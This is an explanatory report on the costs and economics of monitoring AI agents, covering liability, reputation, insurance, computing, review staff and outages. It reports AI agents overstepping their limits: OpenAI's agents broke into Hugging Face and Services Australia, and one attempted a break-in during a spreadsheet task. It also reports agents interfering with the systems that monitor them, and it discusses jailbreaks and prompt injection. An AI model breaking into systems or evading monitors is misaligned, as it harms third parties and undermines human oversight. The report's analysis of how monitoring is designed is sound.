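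Records can also lead to criminal investigations. Florida prosecutors opened one after reading the logs of the Florida State University gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office. The state's separate civil suit alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. If those warnings exist in writing, they will be central to the case.

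This gives a legal department a reason to want fewer records, since a company that doesn't look for misconduct won't produce memos about it that a prosecutor can quote. The worry has some basis, because companies that publish their incidents do give their opponents material that other companies keep private.

Avoiding monitoring so as not to learn of harm is a bad strategy in most cases. Courts and regulators also ask what a company should have known, and the FTC acted against Rite Aid largely because the company had not looked for problems. Chat logs and server records usually exist whether or not anyone monitors them, so evidence of harm may survive even when the company has no evidence that it took care. A company that deletes records once it expects a lawsuit risks a penalty for that alone. The worst position is to pay for a monitor and ignore its alarms, because the company then bears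 the cost and has also created proof that it knew about the problem.

The bank in the earlier examples should therefore record its reviewers' decisions along with the alarms. If the monitor flags the agent's use of a manager's password and a reviewer closes the case, a note saying "manager confirmed by phone that she logged in herself" would help the bank in court two years later. A closed alert with no explanation would look like an ignored warning, even if the reviewer had closed it for the same reason.

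If the bank keeps the only copy of these records, a claimant can argue that staff deleted or altered the awkward entries, and the bank would find this hard to disprove. A copy held by an outside firm makes that argument much weaker. An outside copy would also have simplified California's dispute with OpenAI, because the state could have sought the incident records from someone other than the company under investigation. The bank would lose some control, however, since a court could order the outside firm to hand over records before the bank had a chance to explain them.

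## Reputation, disruption and insurance

An incident causes a company losses long before any court rules on it. Staff have to investigate, other work slows or stops, and customers may leave. Insurance or a supplier contract may shift some of these losses to others.

### What the incidents cost OpenAI

OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing data about its agents' attacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). At that rate, the review would cost about $180 million a year, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI plans to devote more computing power to it. If the court in California counts only the 80 incidents OpenAI reported, the maximum combined penalty for both defendants would be less than OpenAI spends on the review in a day.

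An estimate for the first weeks gives a similar rate. OpenAI staff told a security conference on 5 August that the company had spent 3 million GPU hours (time on the chips that run AI models) investigating the Hugging Face breach. Three experts told Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, that this was worth between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips, and she considers $7 million a safe guess. OpenAI had identified its own agents on 20 July, 16 days before the conference statement, so $7 million works out at roughly $440,000 a day.

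Some of this may not be extra spending. Forlini notes that OpenAI could have taken the computing power from its research budget, and an OpenAI engineer said at the conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security." In that case OpenAI gave up some research, the value of which is hard to estimate from outside.

OpenAI's staff also lost the use of the company's internal software repository. Heavy traffic from the agents knocked it out on 4 July, and OpenAI had rebuilt it by 8 July, according to the company's timeline. OpenAI's technical report says the agents' activity did not affect customer data or the products' functions and availability.

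The delays to new models may have cost more than the review. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the September incident. OpenAI also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Suppose a new model would bring in $500 million a month, but 80% of that would come from customers who will keep paying for the old model until the new one arrives. A month's delay then costs $100 million in sales. The loss grows if a rival releases something better during the delay and customers leave for good.

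A better monitor might not have saved that money. If GPT-6.1 Astra was unsafe, shelving it gave up those sales but avoided a larger loss.

A leading AI company can easily afford a $500,000 review. If its annual revenue is $20 billion, it takes in about $55 million a day, so the review costs less than 1% of one day's sales. But rising revenue wouldn't show that the incidents did no harm. If sales grew from 100 to 120 over six months and would otherwise have grown to 130, the incidents cost the company 10, although its accounts show only growth. Business customers may also have signed contracts for a year or more, so one that lost trust in July might not leave until the following spring.

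OpenAI's failure also created work for its competitors. The Next Web reported that Anthropic audited 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's first incident became public. Anthropic initially disclosed breaches of three organisations.

### Measuring reputation with share prices

Economists estimate what an incident did to a company's reputation with an event study. They compare the company's share-price return after the incident with the return they would have expected from the market's movement that day. The difference is the abnormal return:

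abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

R is the share's return and Rₘ is the market's. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is the share's average return when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from ordinary trading days before the incident. If β is 1.2, α is zero and the market falls 1%, the expected return is −1.2%. If the share actually falls 4%, its abnormal return is −2.8%, or a loss of $1.4 billion for a company worth $50 billion. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

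This figure covers everything investors expect the incident to cost, including fines and repairs. To isolate the reputational cost, a researcher has to subtract those direct costs. If investors expected direct costs of $300 million, the remaining $1.1 billion is the estimated cost of losing customers' and partners' trust. Nobody can observe what investors expected, so the estimate involves some guesswork.

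Share prices also move for unrelated reasons. If this company's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% a day, it will have an abnormal loss of 2.8% or more on about one trading day in 12 without any incident. Researchers therefore average over many incidents. With 120, the standard error of the average is about 0.2 percentage points, small enough to distinguish an average loss of 0.5% from chance.

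Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' market value. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Failures of accuracy hurt the share price most, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. That order is a reason not to treat share prices as a measure of harm, since investors care about the company's losses, and a company may lose nothing when its lending model unfairly rejects an applicant.

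Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found a much larger effect from much less data. The five US firms they examined had an average short-term cumulative abnormal return of −21.04%, while the rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. With only five firms, one very large loss can dominate the average. For example, four losses of 5% and one of 85% would average 21%.

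Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than firms without them. The incidents may have caused this, or struggling firms may be more likely to have incidents. Event studies of ordinary cyberattacks have found average losses nearer 1%, so these five cases are not enough reason for a bank to plan for a loss of 21%.

The choice of benchmark matters more than usual with AI because one company's news affects so many others. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news about the chipmaker Intel lifting the shares of its rival AMD. An industry index that includes AMD then rises, which makes Intel's loss relative to the index look too large. A safety incident could instead make a company's loss look too small. If its shares fall 5% and frightened investors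 push an index of AI companies down 3%, the abnormal return against that index is only about −2%.

The best-known loss linked to an AI error had little to do with monitoring. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of failures of language-model applications, reports that a factual error in a promotional video for Google's chatbot Bard contributed to a $100 billion fall in the value of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A check before release could have caught the error, and investors may have been reacting to signs that Google was falling behind in AI. *RealHarm* reports reputational damage in almost 90% of the incidents it reviewed and names financial loss as the main harm in only two. The 90% probably overstates how often AI failures damage a company's reputation, because such a review can include only failures that attracted attention.

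Small incidents are nearly impossible to detect in a share price. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) argues that Air Canada's chatbot mistake significantly weakened public trust in the airline, although the direct loss was negligible. That may be right, but the effect would be hard to separate from the effects of fares, delays and lost luggage.

The method does not work for private companies. In August, OpenAI was still preparing to list its shares, so it had no daily share price to study. A private company gets a new valuation when it raises money or its investors sell shares, and the price then reflects everything that has happened since the previous deal. Studying a listed investor doesn't help much. If its stake in the private company is 5% of its own value, a 10% fall in that stake moves its shares by 0.5%, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily movements.

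Forlini expects OpenAI's handling of the breach to affect its listing price. Even after OpenAI lists, nobody will know what the price would have been without the breach.

Better data may come from company filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examined 1,901 AI incidents and matched them to the securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk in about half of the matched cases. The paper does not link the incidents to fines, lawsuits or share prices, which it leaves to future research.

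### What companies say they lose

Surveys can include private companies and losses too small to move a share price. The two largest recent ones asked very different questions.

| | IBM, 2026 | EY, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | 975 senior executives in 21 countries |
| Loss measured | Cost of a data breach, whether or not it involved AI | Financial loss from AI-related risks |
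| Period | Breaches from March 2025 to February 2026 | Survey in August and September 2025 |
| Average loss | $4.99 million per breach | $4.4 million per company that had losses |
| Sponsor's interest | Sells security software | Sells advice on managing AI |

The research firm Ponemon Institute carried out IBM's study through 3,558 interviews. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 21% of the organisations had a security incident involving an AI model or application. Two kinds of incident were especially expensive. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, cost an average of $5.89 million. Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data by querying the model, cost $6.07 million.

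According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 42% of incidents involving AI tools that staff used without approval disrupted operations, 35% damaged the organisation's reputation, and about one in five led to a regulatory fine. Across all the breaches studied, 63% of the total cost came from detection and escalation and from lost business.

These amounts are estimates. Ponemon did not draw a random sample or take the costs from financial records, and it believes its selection favoured organisations with mature security programmes. The IBM page that presents the results also promotes Guardium, IBM's product for monitoring and protecting data.

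EY's survey is a weaker guide to what a monitor might save. EY (2025) found that 99% of the companies had lost money because of AI-related risks, and 64% had lost more than $1 million. In a later round, 98% had lost money, and the average loss was $4.9 million. That average is close to IBM's figure only by coincidence, since IBM measured the cost of a breach and EY counted many kinds of AI-related losses. EY's total includes time and capital sunk into pilot projects, and monitoring wouldn't prevent spending on projects that nobody needed. EY also says only 11% of chief financial officers can match key AI risks to the right controls, so many respondents probably couldn't say which losses better controls would have prevented.

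### Which losses a missing control caused

Both sponsors use their surveys to argue that controls save money. IBM says that using AI and automation in security saves an average of $1.93 million per breach. This is the difference between the average loss at organisations that used such tools extensively ($4 million) and at those that used none ($5.93 million). ComplexDiscovery points out that the study didn't account for how well the organisations ran the rest of their security. A company with good access controls, trained staff and a practised response team is more likely to buy these tools and also more likely to contain a breach quickly without them.

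EY reports that companies with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to see better revenue growth and 65% more likely to see better cost savings. But successful companies can afford more monitoring, so success could lead to monitoring rather than result from it. The survey also can't show that monitoring prevented losses altogether. If 99% of 975 companies had a loss, only about ten did not. Even if all ten had real-time monitoring, they would be a small minority of the companies with it, assuming that group was sizeable.

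IBM's figures on access controls are more suggestive. Among organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI systems. By comparison, 40% of all the breached organisations in the study had such controls. If "access controls" meant the same thing in both questions, every 1,000 breached organisations would split as follows.

| | With access controls | Without |
|---|---|---|
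| Organisations | 400 | 600 |
| AI-related breaches | 17 | 193 |
| Share with an AI-related breach | 4% | 32% |

An eightfold difference is hard to dismiss, although some of it probably comes from other things that careful organisations do. Staff who have just investigated an AI breach are also more likely to know that a control was missing. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach of some kind, so the table can't show how many avoided one because of their controls.

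To attribute the loss from a single incident to a missing monitor, a company has to ask whether the monitor would have prevented it. A monitor prevents a loss only if it raises an alarm, somebody acts in time and the action works. If the chances of these are 90%, 50% and 80%, the monitor would have had a 36% chance of preventing the loss. The company can therefore attribute only 36% of the loss to the missing monitor, even though the monitor is quite accurate.

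OpenAI has acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some early signs of the Hugging Face breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The full cost of the breach would therefore overstate what buying a monitor could save.

The cost of OpenAI's review is more directly connected to the lack of monitoring, because much of the work is looking for misconduct that nobody caught at the time. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that he wasn't sure why any leading AI company wouldn't constantly monitor its agents' logs. Constant monitoring would also have used computing power, so part of the $500,000 a day is spending that OpenAI postponed, and only the rest is a loss.

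A company could properly measure a monitor's effect by switching it on for a randomly chosen half of its agents and comparing the two halves' losses. The bank in the earlier examples has too few cases for this. It opens 50 accounts in five months, so if one account in 1,000 led to a serious loss, it would wait about eight years for the first.

### How an insurer would price a monitor

An insurer with many customers that use AI could learn faster how well monitors work, because it sees claims from companies with and without them. It also loses money if it overestimates how much a monitor helps, so it has a better reason to be accurate than a survey sponsor does.

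The basic price of a policy is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, plus the insurer's expenses and a margin for uncertainty. A 2% chance of losing $5 million in a year gives an expected loss of $100,000. If a reliable monitor halves that chance, the insurer saves $50,000 a year on average and could cut the premium by up to about that much.

The insurer might give a larger discount for an independent monitor if it didn't trust the customer to keep using its own. A company with insurance has less reason to prevent losses, and the insurer can't see whether staff have switched the monitor off or stopped reading its alerts. If the insurer expects an in-house monitor to be useless a third of the time, the saving falls from $50,000 to about $33,000. An outside monitor that the company can't switch off would then be worth an extra discount of up to $17,000, even if it detected no more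 than a working in-house monitor.

A bank can find out whether an insurer thinks independent monitoring reduces risk by asking for three quotes: one with no monitor, one with the bank's own monitor and one with an independent monitor. A lower price for the third would be useful evidence, though the insurer might offer a discount to win business or to promote a monitoring company it works with.

Insurers also face the risk that AI may cause losses for many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 banks, each with a 1% chance per year of a $5 million loss. If the losses are unrelated, about ten banks will claim in a typical year, for $50 million, and more than 20 claims would be rare. If all the banks rent the same model and a failure would hit them all at once, there is a 1% chance per year of $5 billion in claims. The average yearly cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more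 money in reserve, and would have to charge more for the cover or limit how much it sells.

Independent monitors could reduce this risk if the banks used different ones. If every bank bought the same popular monitor, a fault in it could expose them all at once. An insurer might therefore have reason to offer a discount to a bank that used a less common monitor, even if it was slightly less accurate.

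An insurer that can't estimate the risk can exclude AI from the policy, which leaves the whole loss with the customer. A policy that doesn't mention AI can also lead to a dispute. Forlini notes that the law doesn't yet settle whether OpenAI's agents count as an extension of the company or as separate entities. Liability policies commonly exclude the customer's own deliberate wrongdoing, so a claim after an agent's break-in could depend on the answer. The bank should ask the insurer for a written answer before it buys the policy.

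Other policies pay only if the customer does certain things. If a policy required the bank to monitor "all agent activity", a gap like the one in OpenAI's Codex monitoring could give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim. A safer wording would require the bank to test its monitoring coverage every month and fix any gap within a set number of days.

### What a contract can pass on

A bank that rents its agent may recover only part of its losses from the supplier when the agent fails, because software contracts often limit the supplier's liability, for example to one year's fees. Under that limit, if the bank pays $300,000 a year and the agent causes a $5 million loss, the bank would bear at least $4.7 million. It might do better to negotiate for terms that make a loss less likely than for compensation.

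Suppliers may offer "continuous monitoring" as a contract term. Parker and McKinney (2026), in *How Contracts Can Address Agentic AI Monitoring Risk*, ask what that promise means if an agent can interfere with the systems that detect and report its behaviour. The question is practical because OpenAI's own agents were able to do this.

A more useful clause would state which actions the monitor covers, forbid the agent from holding any password that controls the monitor, and require a copy of the log to be kept where neither the agent nor the supplier can alter it. It would also set a deadline for the supplier to tell the bank about a failure. The bank could ask for the right to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches, and for a refund or a right to cancel if the result falls below an agreed level. A refund for a failed test is easier to collect than damages after an incident,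 because the bank doesn't have to prove that the monitor's failure caused a loss.

Contracts do not protect people who never signed them. Hugging Face and Services Australia had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, yet both had to investigate break-ins by its agents. *Whose Risks Count?* concludes that securities filings record the risks AI companies face but not the harms to other people. A company that buys only as much monitoring as its own losses justify will therefore buy too little to protect everyone its agents can reach.

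## What monitoring costs, and the complexity it adds

In 2025 Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, which block dangerous requests and replies, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run its Claude model. A later version adds about 1%. A company that uses a monitor also has to store logs, accept some delay, pay people to review alarms, and connect the monitor to every system the agent uses. For a small user such as the bank in the earlier examples, people will probably cost far more than computing.

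### Computing

The computing cost of a language-model monitor depends on how much text it reads and writes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula, which in simplified form is

cost = price of reading × tokens read + price of writing × tokens written per score × number of scores

Some monitors score the same action several times and average the results. Generating five scores costs five times as much as generating one, but the cost of reading the input stays the same.

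How often the monitor rereads the agent's history affects the cost more. Suppose a task produces 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once, by itself, reads 100,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole history after every message reads about 5 million. With rereading, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the tokens read, but the monitor can catch a theft spread over several steps that each look innocent. Rereading after every tenth message takes only 550,000 tokens, but the agent can send up to nine more messages before the monitor checks again.

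In *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), one agent monitor used 2,300 to 3,400 tokens to set up each task and another 3,600 to 4,700 for every step, about 90% of them for reading. *Insights Generator* (2026) quotes Anthropic's list prices at the time of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written for the small Haiku 4.5 model, and five times as much for the larger Opus 4.6. At 4,000 tokens a step, monitoring would cost about half a cent per step with Haiku and 2.8 cents with Opus.

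A company whose agents take 10 million actions a day would therefore pay about $20 million a year for monitoring with Haiku, or $100 million with Opus. If the bank's agent researched 1,000 prospects in five months and took 500 steps on each, monitoring every step with Opus would cost only $14,000.

Searching finished logs for recurring problems is cheaper still. *Insights Generator* compared five systems that do this. Their average cost ranged from $5 to $44 per analysis, and their average time from 15 to 48 minutes. Running the most expensive system every night would cost about $16,000 a year, or more with longer logs.

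### How Anthropic made its classifiers cheaper

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also made Claude refuse more often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

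*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then redesigned the system. Anthropic first replaced separate checks of the user's request and Claude's reply with one classifier that reads both together. This caught more attacks but used 50% more compute. Next, it added a smaller model to screen the traffic, so the larger one read only about 10% of it. Finally, it replaced the smaller model with an activation probe.

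| System | Computing cost, compared with the earlier design | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and reply | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small model, then larger classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe adds little computation because Claude has already done most of the work to write its reply. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate model needs 8 billion. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The final system was also harder to break than the earlier ones, so Anthropic reduced computation without weakening protection.

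The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the earlier design, it refused only 0.073% of real queries, and 0.05% is about a third lower than that. The 0.05% also includes every query the system would have refused, some of which may have been dangerous.

Other companies can't safely budget for a 1% overhead either. Anthropic calculated that figure for Claude Opus 4, an expensive model, and the same classifiers would probably add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper one. The classifiers also check only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A monitor that determines whether an agent may use a password has to examine a much wider range of behaviour.

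An independent monitor may also be unable to use the method that needs the least computing. A probe needs access to the model's internal activity, which a bank that rents Claude doesn't have. Without the probe, the most efficient system in the table needs about eight times as much computing. A provider could avoid much of this extra computing by running the probe itself and passing the scores to the outside monitor, but the monitor would then depend on the provider for part of its evidence.

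### Storage and delay

Storage alone is unlikely to make a complete record of a bank's agents too expensive, though Srikumar and Nguyen consider such a record too expensive to keep and process. Suppose each step produces 16 kilobytes of text, or about 4,000 tokens, and storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month. The 500,000 steps in the bank example would need eight gigabytes and cost 16 cents a month. Copies of documents and screenshots would need more space, but even 1,000 times as much data would cost $160 a month.

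Storage becomes expensive for the largest companies. At the same price, the 50 petabytes of data that OpenAI is searching for past misconduct would cost $1 million a month to store. Searching the data adds to the cost, because models or people have to read it.

How much a delay matters depends on when the check runs. *RadCoT* describes a language-model tool that checks radiology reports for errors. The tool's more thorough method increased processing time by 68%, and a check with GPT-4o took about seven seconds per report. A delay of that length is acceptable just before a radiologist signs a report but less so during live dictation.

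A seven-second check before each of 500 steps would add almost an hour to the processing of one of the bank's files. That delay would hardly be noticeable in a process that takes 15 business days, but a programmer waiting for a coding agent would notice it. If the monitor checked only the 20 steps in which the agent logged in somewhere or sent something, the delay would be a little over two minutes.

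### Review staff

People are often the largest expense in monitoring. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for errors in 1,000 radiology reports. The reports were not AI-generated, but reviewing the alarms is similar to the work of monitoring an AI system. A single prompt flagged about 190 reports, only 12 of which contained real errors. The researchers then added a step that removed irrelevant text and another that rechecked each alarm. This version flagged 88 reports, 14 of them correctly, and the models' cost fell from $9.72 to $5.57.

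A radiologist's time costs about $4.74 a minute in the United States. At one minute per flagged report, reviewing the alarms would cost about $900 with the single prompt and $417 with the improved version. Even after the improvement, human review would cost 75 times as much as computing. Money spent on a better filter can save far more in staff time, provided the filter doesn't discard real alarms. We can't fully determine from the study whether the improved version discarded any, because nobody checked the reports that no model had flagged.

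In the earlier example with 10 million actions a day, reviewing the filtered alarms took 49 staff hours a day, which costs about $1.1 million a year at $60 an hour. The bank would have fewer alarms but might still need somebody on duty at all times. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them, so round-the-clock cover takes at least five people. If each costs $120,000 a year, the bank pays $600,000 even in a year with hardly any alarms. It could save much of this by letting an alarm pause the agent overnight until staff arrive.

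### What hospitals have measured

Hospitals have more experience than most of monitoring AI in a regulated field, but they rarely publish the full cost. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) examined 12 cases of hospitals using AI for work such as documentation and scheduling, and found no estimate of monitoring costs that another hospital could adopt. This is partly because existing staff often do the monitoring, which leaves them less time for other work but doesn't appear as a new expense.

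Studies have estimated the cost of some parts of monitoring. In a test on 344 cases, *FLARE* (2026) found that evaluating an imaging model cost 25.49 Canadian dollars per case. Radiologists' time made up 84% of this, with 22 minutes to label each case and seven to review the result. The estimate depends heavily on radiologists' pay, which *FLARE* assumed to be 0.74 Canadian dollars a minute. At the American rate, the same 29 minutes would cost US$137.

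Integration can take longer than the checking itself. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that auditing two models for fairness and reliability at Stanford took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months, or about three hours a week. The article doesn't explain the slow pace, but waiting for data, approvals and colleagues would account for it. A bank that planned only for the 115 hours would badly underestimate the wait for results.

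Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose two statistical tests that would need few cases labelled by experts. One would detect when a model's input data have changed, and the other would check whether its accuracy has fallen. This is a position paper, so it doesn't show how much a hospital would save.

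### A break-even example

Suppose a company is considering an independent monitor that costs $950,000 a year. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Review staff, day and night | $600,000 |
| Integration and testing | $220,000 |
| Computing | $50,000 |
| Delay, including work held up by false alarms | $50,000 |
| Log storage and search | $30,000 |
| Total | $950,000 |

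A serious incident would cost the company $20 million, and there is an 8% chance of one each year. The expected loss is therefore $1.6 million a year. If the monitor prevents 60% of incidents, it saves $960,000 a year on average, which is $10,000 more than it costs.

That margin is too small to guide a decision. If the chance of an incident were 7%, the monitor would save $840,000 but leave the company $110,000 worse off. At 8%, a company has a serious incident about once every 12 or 13 years, so it can't tell from its own experience which figure is right.

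The case for buying an independent monitor is much weaker if an in-house monitor already prevents 50% of incidents. At worst, the independent monitor catches the same incidents plus another 10% of all incidents, which adds only $160,000 a year. If the two monitors' misses are unrelated, the independent one stops 60% of the incidents that the in-house one misses, or 30% of all incidents, worth $480,000 a year.

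| Existing protection | Extra incidents prevented | Yearly saving | Chance of an incident needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $960,000 | 7.9% a year |
| In-house monitor, unrelated misses | 30% | $480,000 | 15.8% a year |
| In-house monitor, greatest possible overlap | 10% | $160,000 | 47.5% a year |

Sharing the monitor could make it affordable. An outside firm that monitored ten banks might need only one review team. If each bank paid $60,000 for reviewers instead of $600,000, its total cost would fall to $410,000, and a second monitor whose misses were unrelated to the first's would pay for itself. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* similarly suggests that small hospitals could share resources through regional networks.

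If the company replaces its in-house monitor instead of adding to it, it should be willing to pay up to $160,000 a year more for the independent one.

### Harm to outsiders

The $20 million includes only the company's own losses. Suppose the same incident costs other people and organisations another $30 million, because an agent exposes clients' data or breaks into somebody else's computers. A second monitor with unrelated misses would then prevent expected losses of $1.2 million a year, more than its cost of $950,000. But the company would save only $480,000 of that, so it wouldn't buy the monitor if it considered only its own losses.

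The main economic argument for a legal duty to monitor rests on externalities, which are costs that fall on outsiders. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops saw this problem in AI: developers and deployers have few requirements or incentives to worry about harm to other people.

Fines and lawsuits can also make a company pay for the harm it causes, but only if somebody discovers the harm and traces it to the company. If one incident in four were discovered, a fine would have to be four times the outsiders' loss, or $120 million, to give the company the right incentive. The maximum fine for a first violation under the California, New York and Illinois laws is $1 million. Victims also can't sue over an intrusion they don't know about.

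A legal duty to run a second monitor can also cost more than it saves. If the two monitors overlapped as much as possible, the second would prevent only $400,000 of losses a year, including harm to outsiders, which is less than it would cost. A legislator could reduce this risk by limiting the duty to agents that can seriously harm outsiders and letting a company meet it with any second monitor that catches enough of what the first one misses.

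### Too many alarms

A second monitor usually adds alarms, and staff who get too many stop reading them properly. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres, which handle alerts about cyberattacks.

The best-supported remedy is to filter alarms in stages. The radiology study more than halved the number of flagged reports without finding fewer errors, and Anthropic's probe kept about 94% of traffic away from the expensive classifier. Neither result comes from monitoring working agents, so a company would still have to measure how many harmful actions its own filter misses.

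Sampling is cheaper but has a narrower use. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that network engineers coped with growing traffic by recording, for example, only one packet of data in 1,000. This works well for spotting a general change in traffic but badly for catching rare harms. If 100 of 10 million daily actions are harmful, a sample of one in 1,000 will include a harmful action only about once every ten days, which is too rarely to stop a particular theft.

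Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend concentrating on the riskiest uses, so that an agent checking loan applications gets more attention than one summarising meetings. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* similarly advises hospitals to monitor AI more often where it has a greater effect on patients' safety. The advice is sensible, but neither source measured how much harm it prevents or fails to prevent.

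A company should judge an agent's risk by what the agent can access, not by how routine its task sounds. One OpenAI agent attempted a break-in while completing a spreadsheet. An agent that summarises meetings needs little monitoring if it can open only transcripts, but much more if it can also send emails.

### Private data in another company's hands

A monitor of the bank's onboarding agent would see passport details, bank balances and allegations of crime. If an outside firm runs the monitor, another organisation holds this information and could lose it. Rao and colleagues note that companies can't always lawfully share activity logs without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Even with names removed, the time and details of an agent's actions can reveal whom it was working for.

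The bank could run the outside firm's software on its own servers and send the firm only the alarms. It could also replace sensitive details with codes. If the same date of birth always produced the same code, the monitor could still detect two different dates in one file. But it could not detect that one date was probably a typing error for the other, or that a client was too young to have earned a fortune in the 1980s.

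This is a trade-off between privacy and detail, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. They do not report how many problems a monitor misses when it receives codes or summaries instead of the full data. The bank could find out by running the same planted errors through the monitor twice, once with the full data and once with the codes.

An independent monitor doesn't need to keep everything it reads. It could delete ordinary files after a fixed period and keep those connected with an alarm for longer, as long as the bank retained whatever the law required.

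### Logs scattered across suppliers

The bank's suppliers may each hold part of the record of what the bank's agent did. Rao and colleagues report that even within one large system, communication delays make it impossible to capture what every agent is doing at the same instant. A monitor might misjudge both the agent's login and the refusal that prompted it if the record of the login arrives first.

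Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to agree on a common format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and which data it opened. Until that happens, which will take time, the bank could route all its agent's outside requests through a single gateway that it controls. The gateway would record the refusal and the login in the right order, whatever the suppliers chose to share, but it wouldn't show what happened inside their systems.

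Mayo Clinic provides some evidence for monitoring at a central point. Its radiology department runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms more than 10,000 times a week, and one program directs scans to the right algorithm. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, report that weekly counts for two of the algorithms suddenly fell to zero. In one case, somebody had changed the description attached to the scans, so the program no longer recognised them. A simple count revealed both problems, which a monitor that examined only answers would have missed because neither algorithm had given a wrong one. But Mayo Clinic owns both the algorithms and the program that connects them, so it can collect these counts much more easily than an organisation that has to gather records from several suppliers.

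### Who has to act

A second monitor can also lead each side to think the other is handling a problem. For example, an outside firm might send a bank an alarm and consider its job done, while the bank assumes the firm would phone about anything serious.

Hospitals have had this difficulty even without an outside monitor. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* found in interviews that most institutions or research groups relied on improvised methods. One participant recalled that nobody had monitored anything five years earlier. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those did not continuously check for performance drift.

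Organizations can address this by naming a person to respond to each kind of alarm and giving that person the authority and time to do it. A case from UW Health in Wisconsin, which used AI to draft clinical notes, suggests that this works. Staff reviewed the results every week. After a template change, the accuracy of diagnosis codes in the notes fell from 79% to 35%. Wang and Wang report that UW Health detected the drop through its monitoring, redesigned the template and trained its staff. The case has no comparison group, so it can't show how long the problem would have lasted otherwise, but UW Health clearly had people who could fix it.

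The bank's contract with the outside firm should specify who can pause the agent, how quickly the bank must acknowledge an alarm, and whom the firm calls if nobody responds.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update was for Falcon, software that customers had installed to monitor their computers for attacks and block them. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion.

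The update was a small file of rules for recognising attacks. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the rules used 21 pieces of information but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it crashed. A bug in the program CrowdStrike used to check such files before release had let this one through. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers could not run long enough to download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand.

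A small mistake did so much damage partly because Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash stops the whole computer. CrowdStrike had also sent the file to all its customers at once. Customers could delay new versions of the software itself, but not files of rules.

Staged updates can limit the damage from a faulty file, and CrowdStrike adopted them afterwards. If the file had gone first to 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed and CrowdStrike could have stopped the rollout. Staging works well for faults that appear immediately, but a monitor that slowly began to miss more attacks could pass through every stage before anyone noticed. Staging also delays new rules for most customers, which is dangerous if attackers are already using the method a rule detects.

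The operator of an AI monitor would have to roll out changes to its settings and instructions in stages, as well as changes to its software. A new threshold or a reworded instruction to the monitoring model could make the monitor block thousands of legitimate actions, just as a file of rules crashed the computers of Falcon's customers. The operator could test each change on recorded cases first and then on a few agents.

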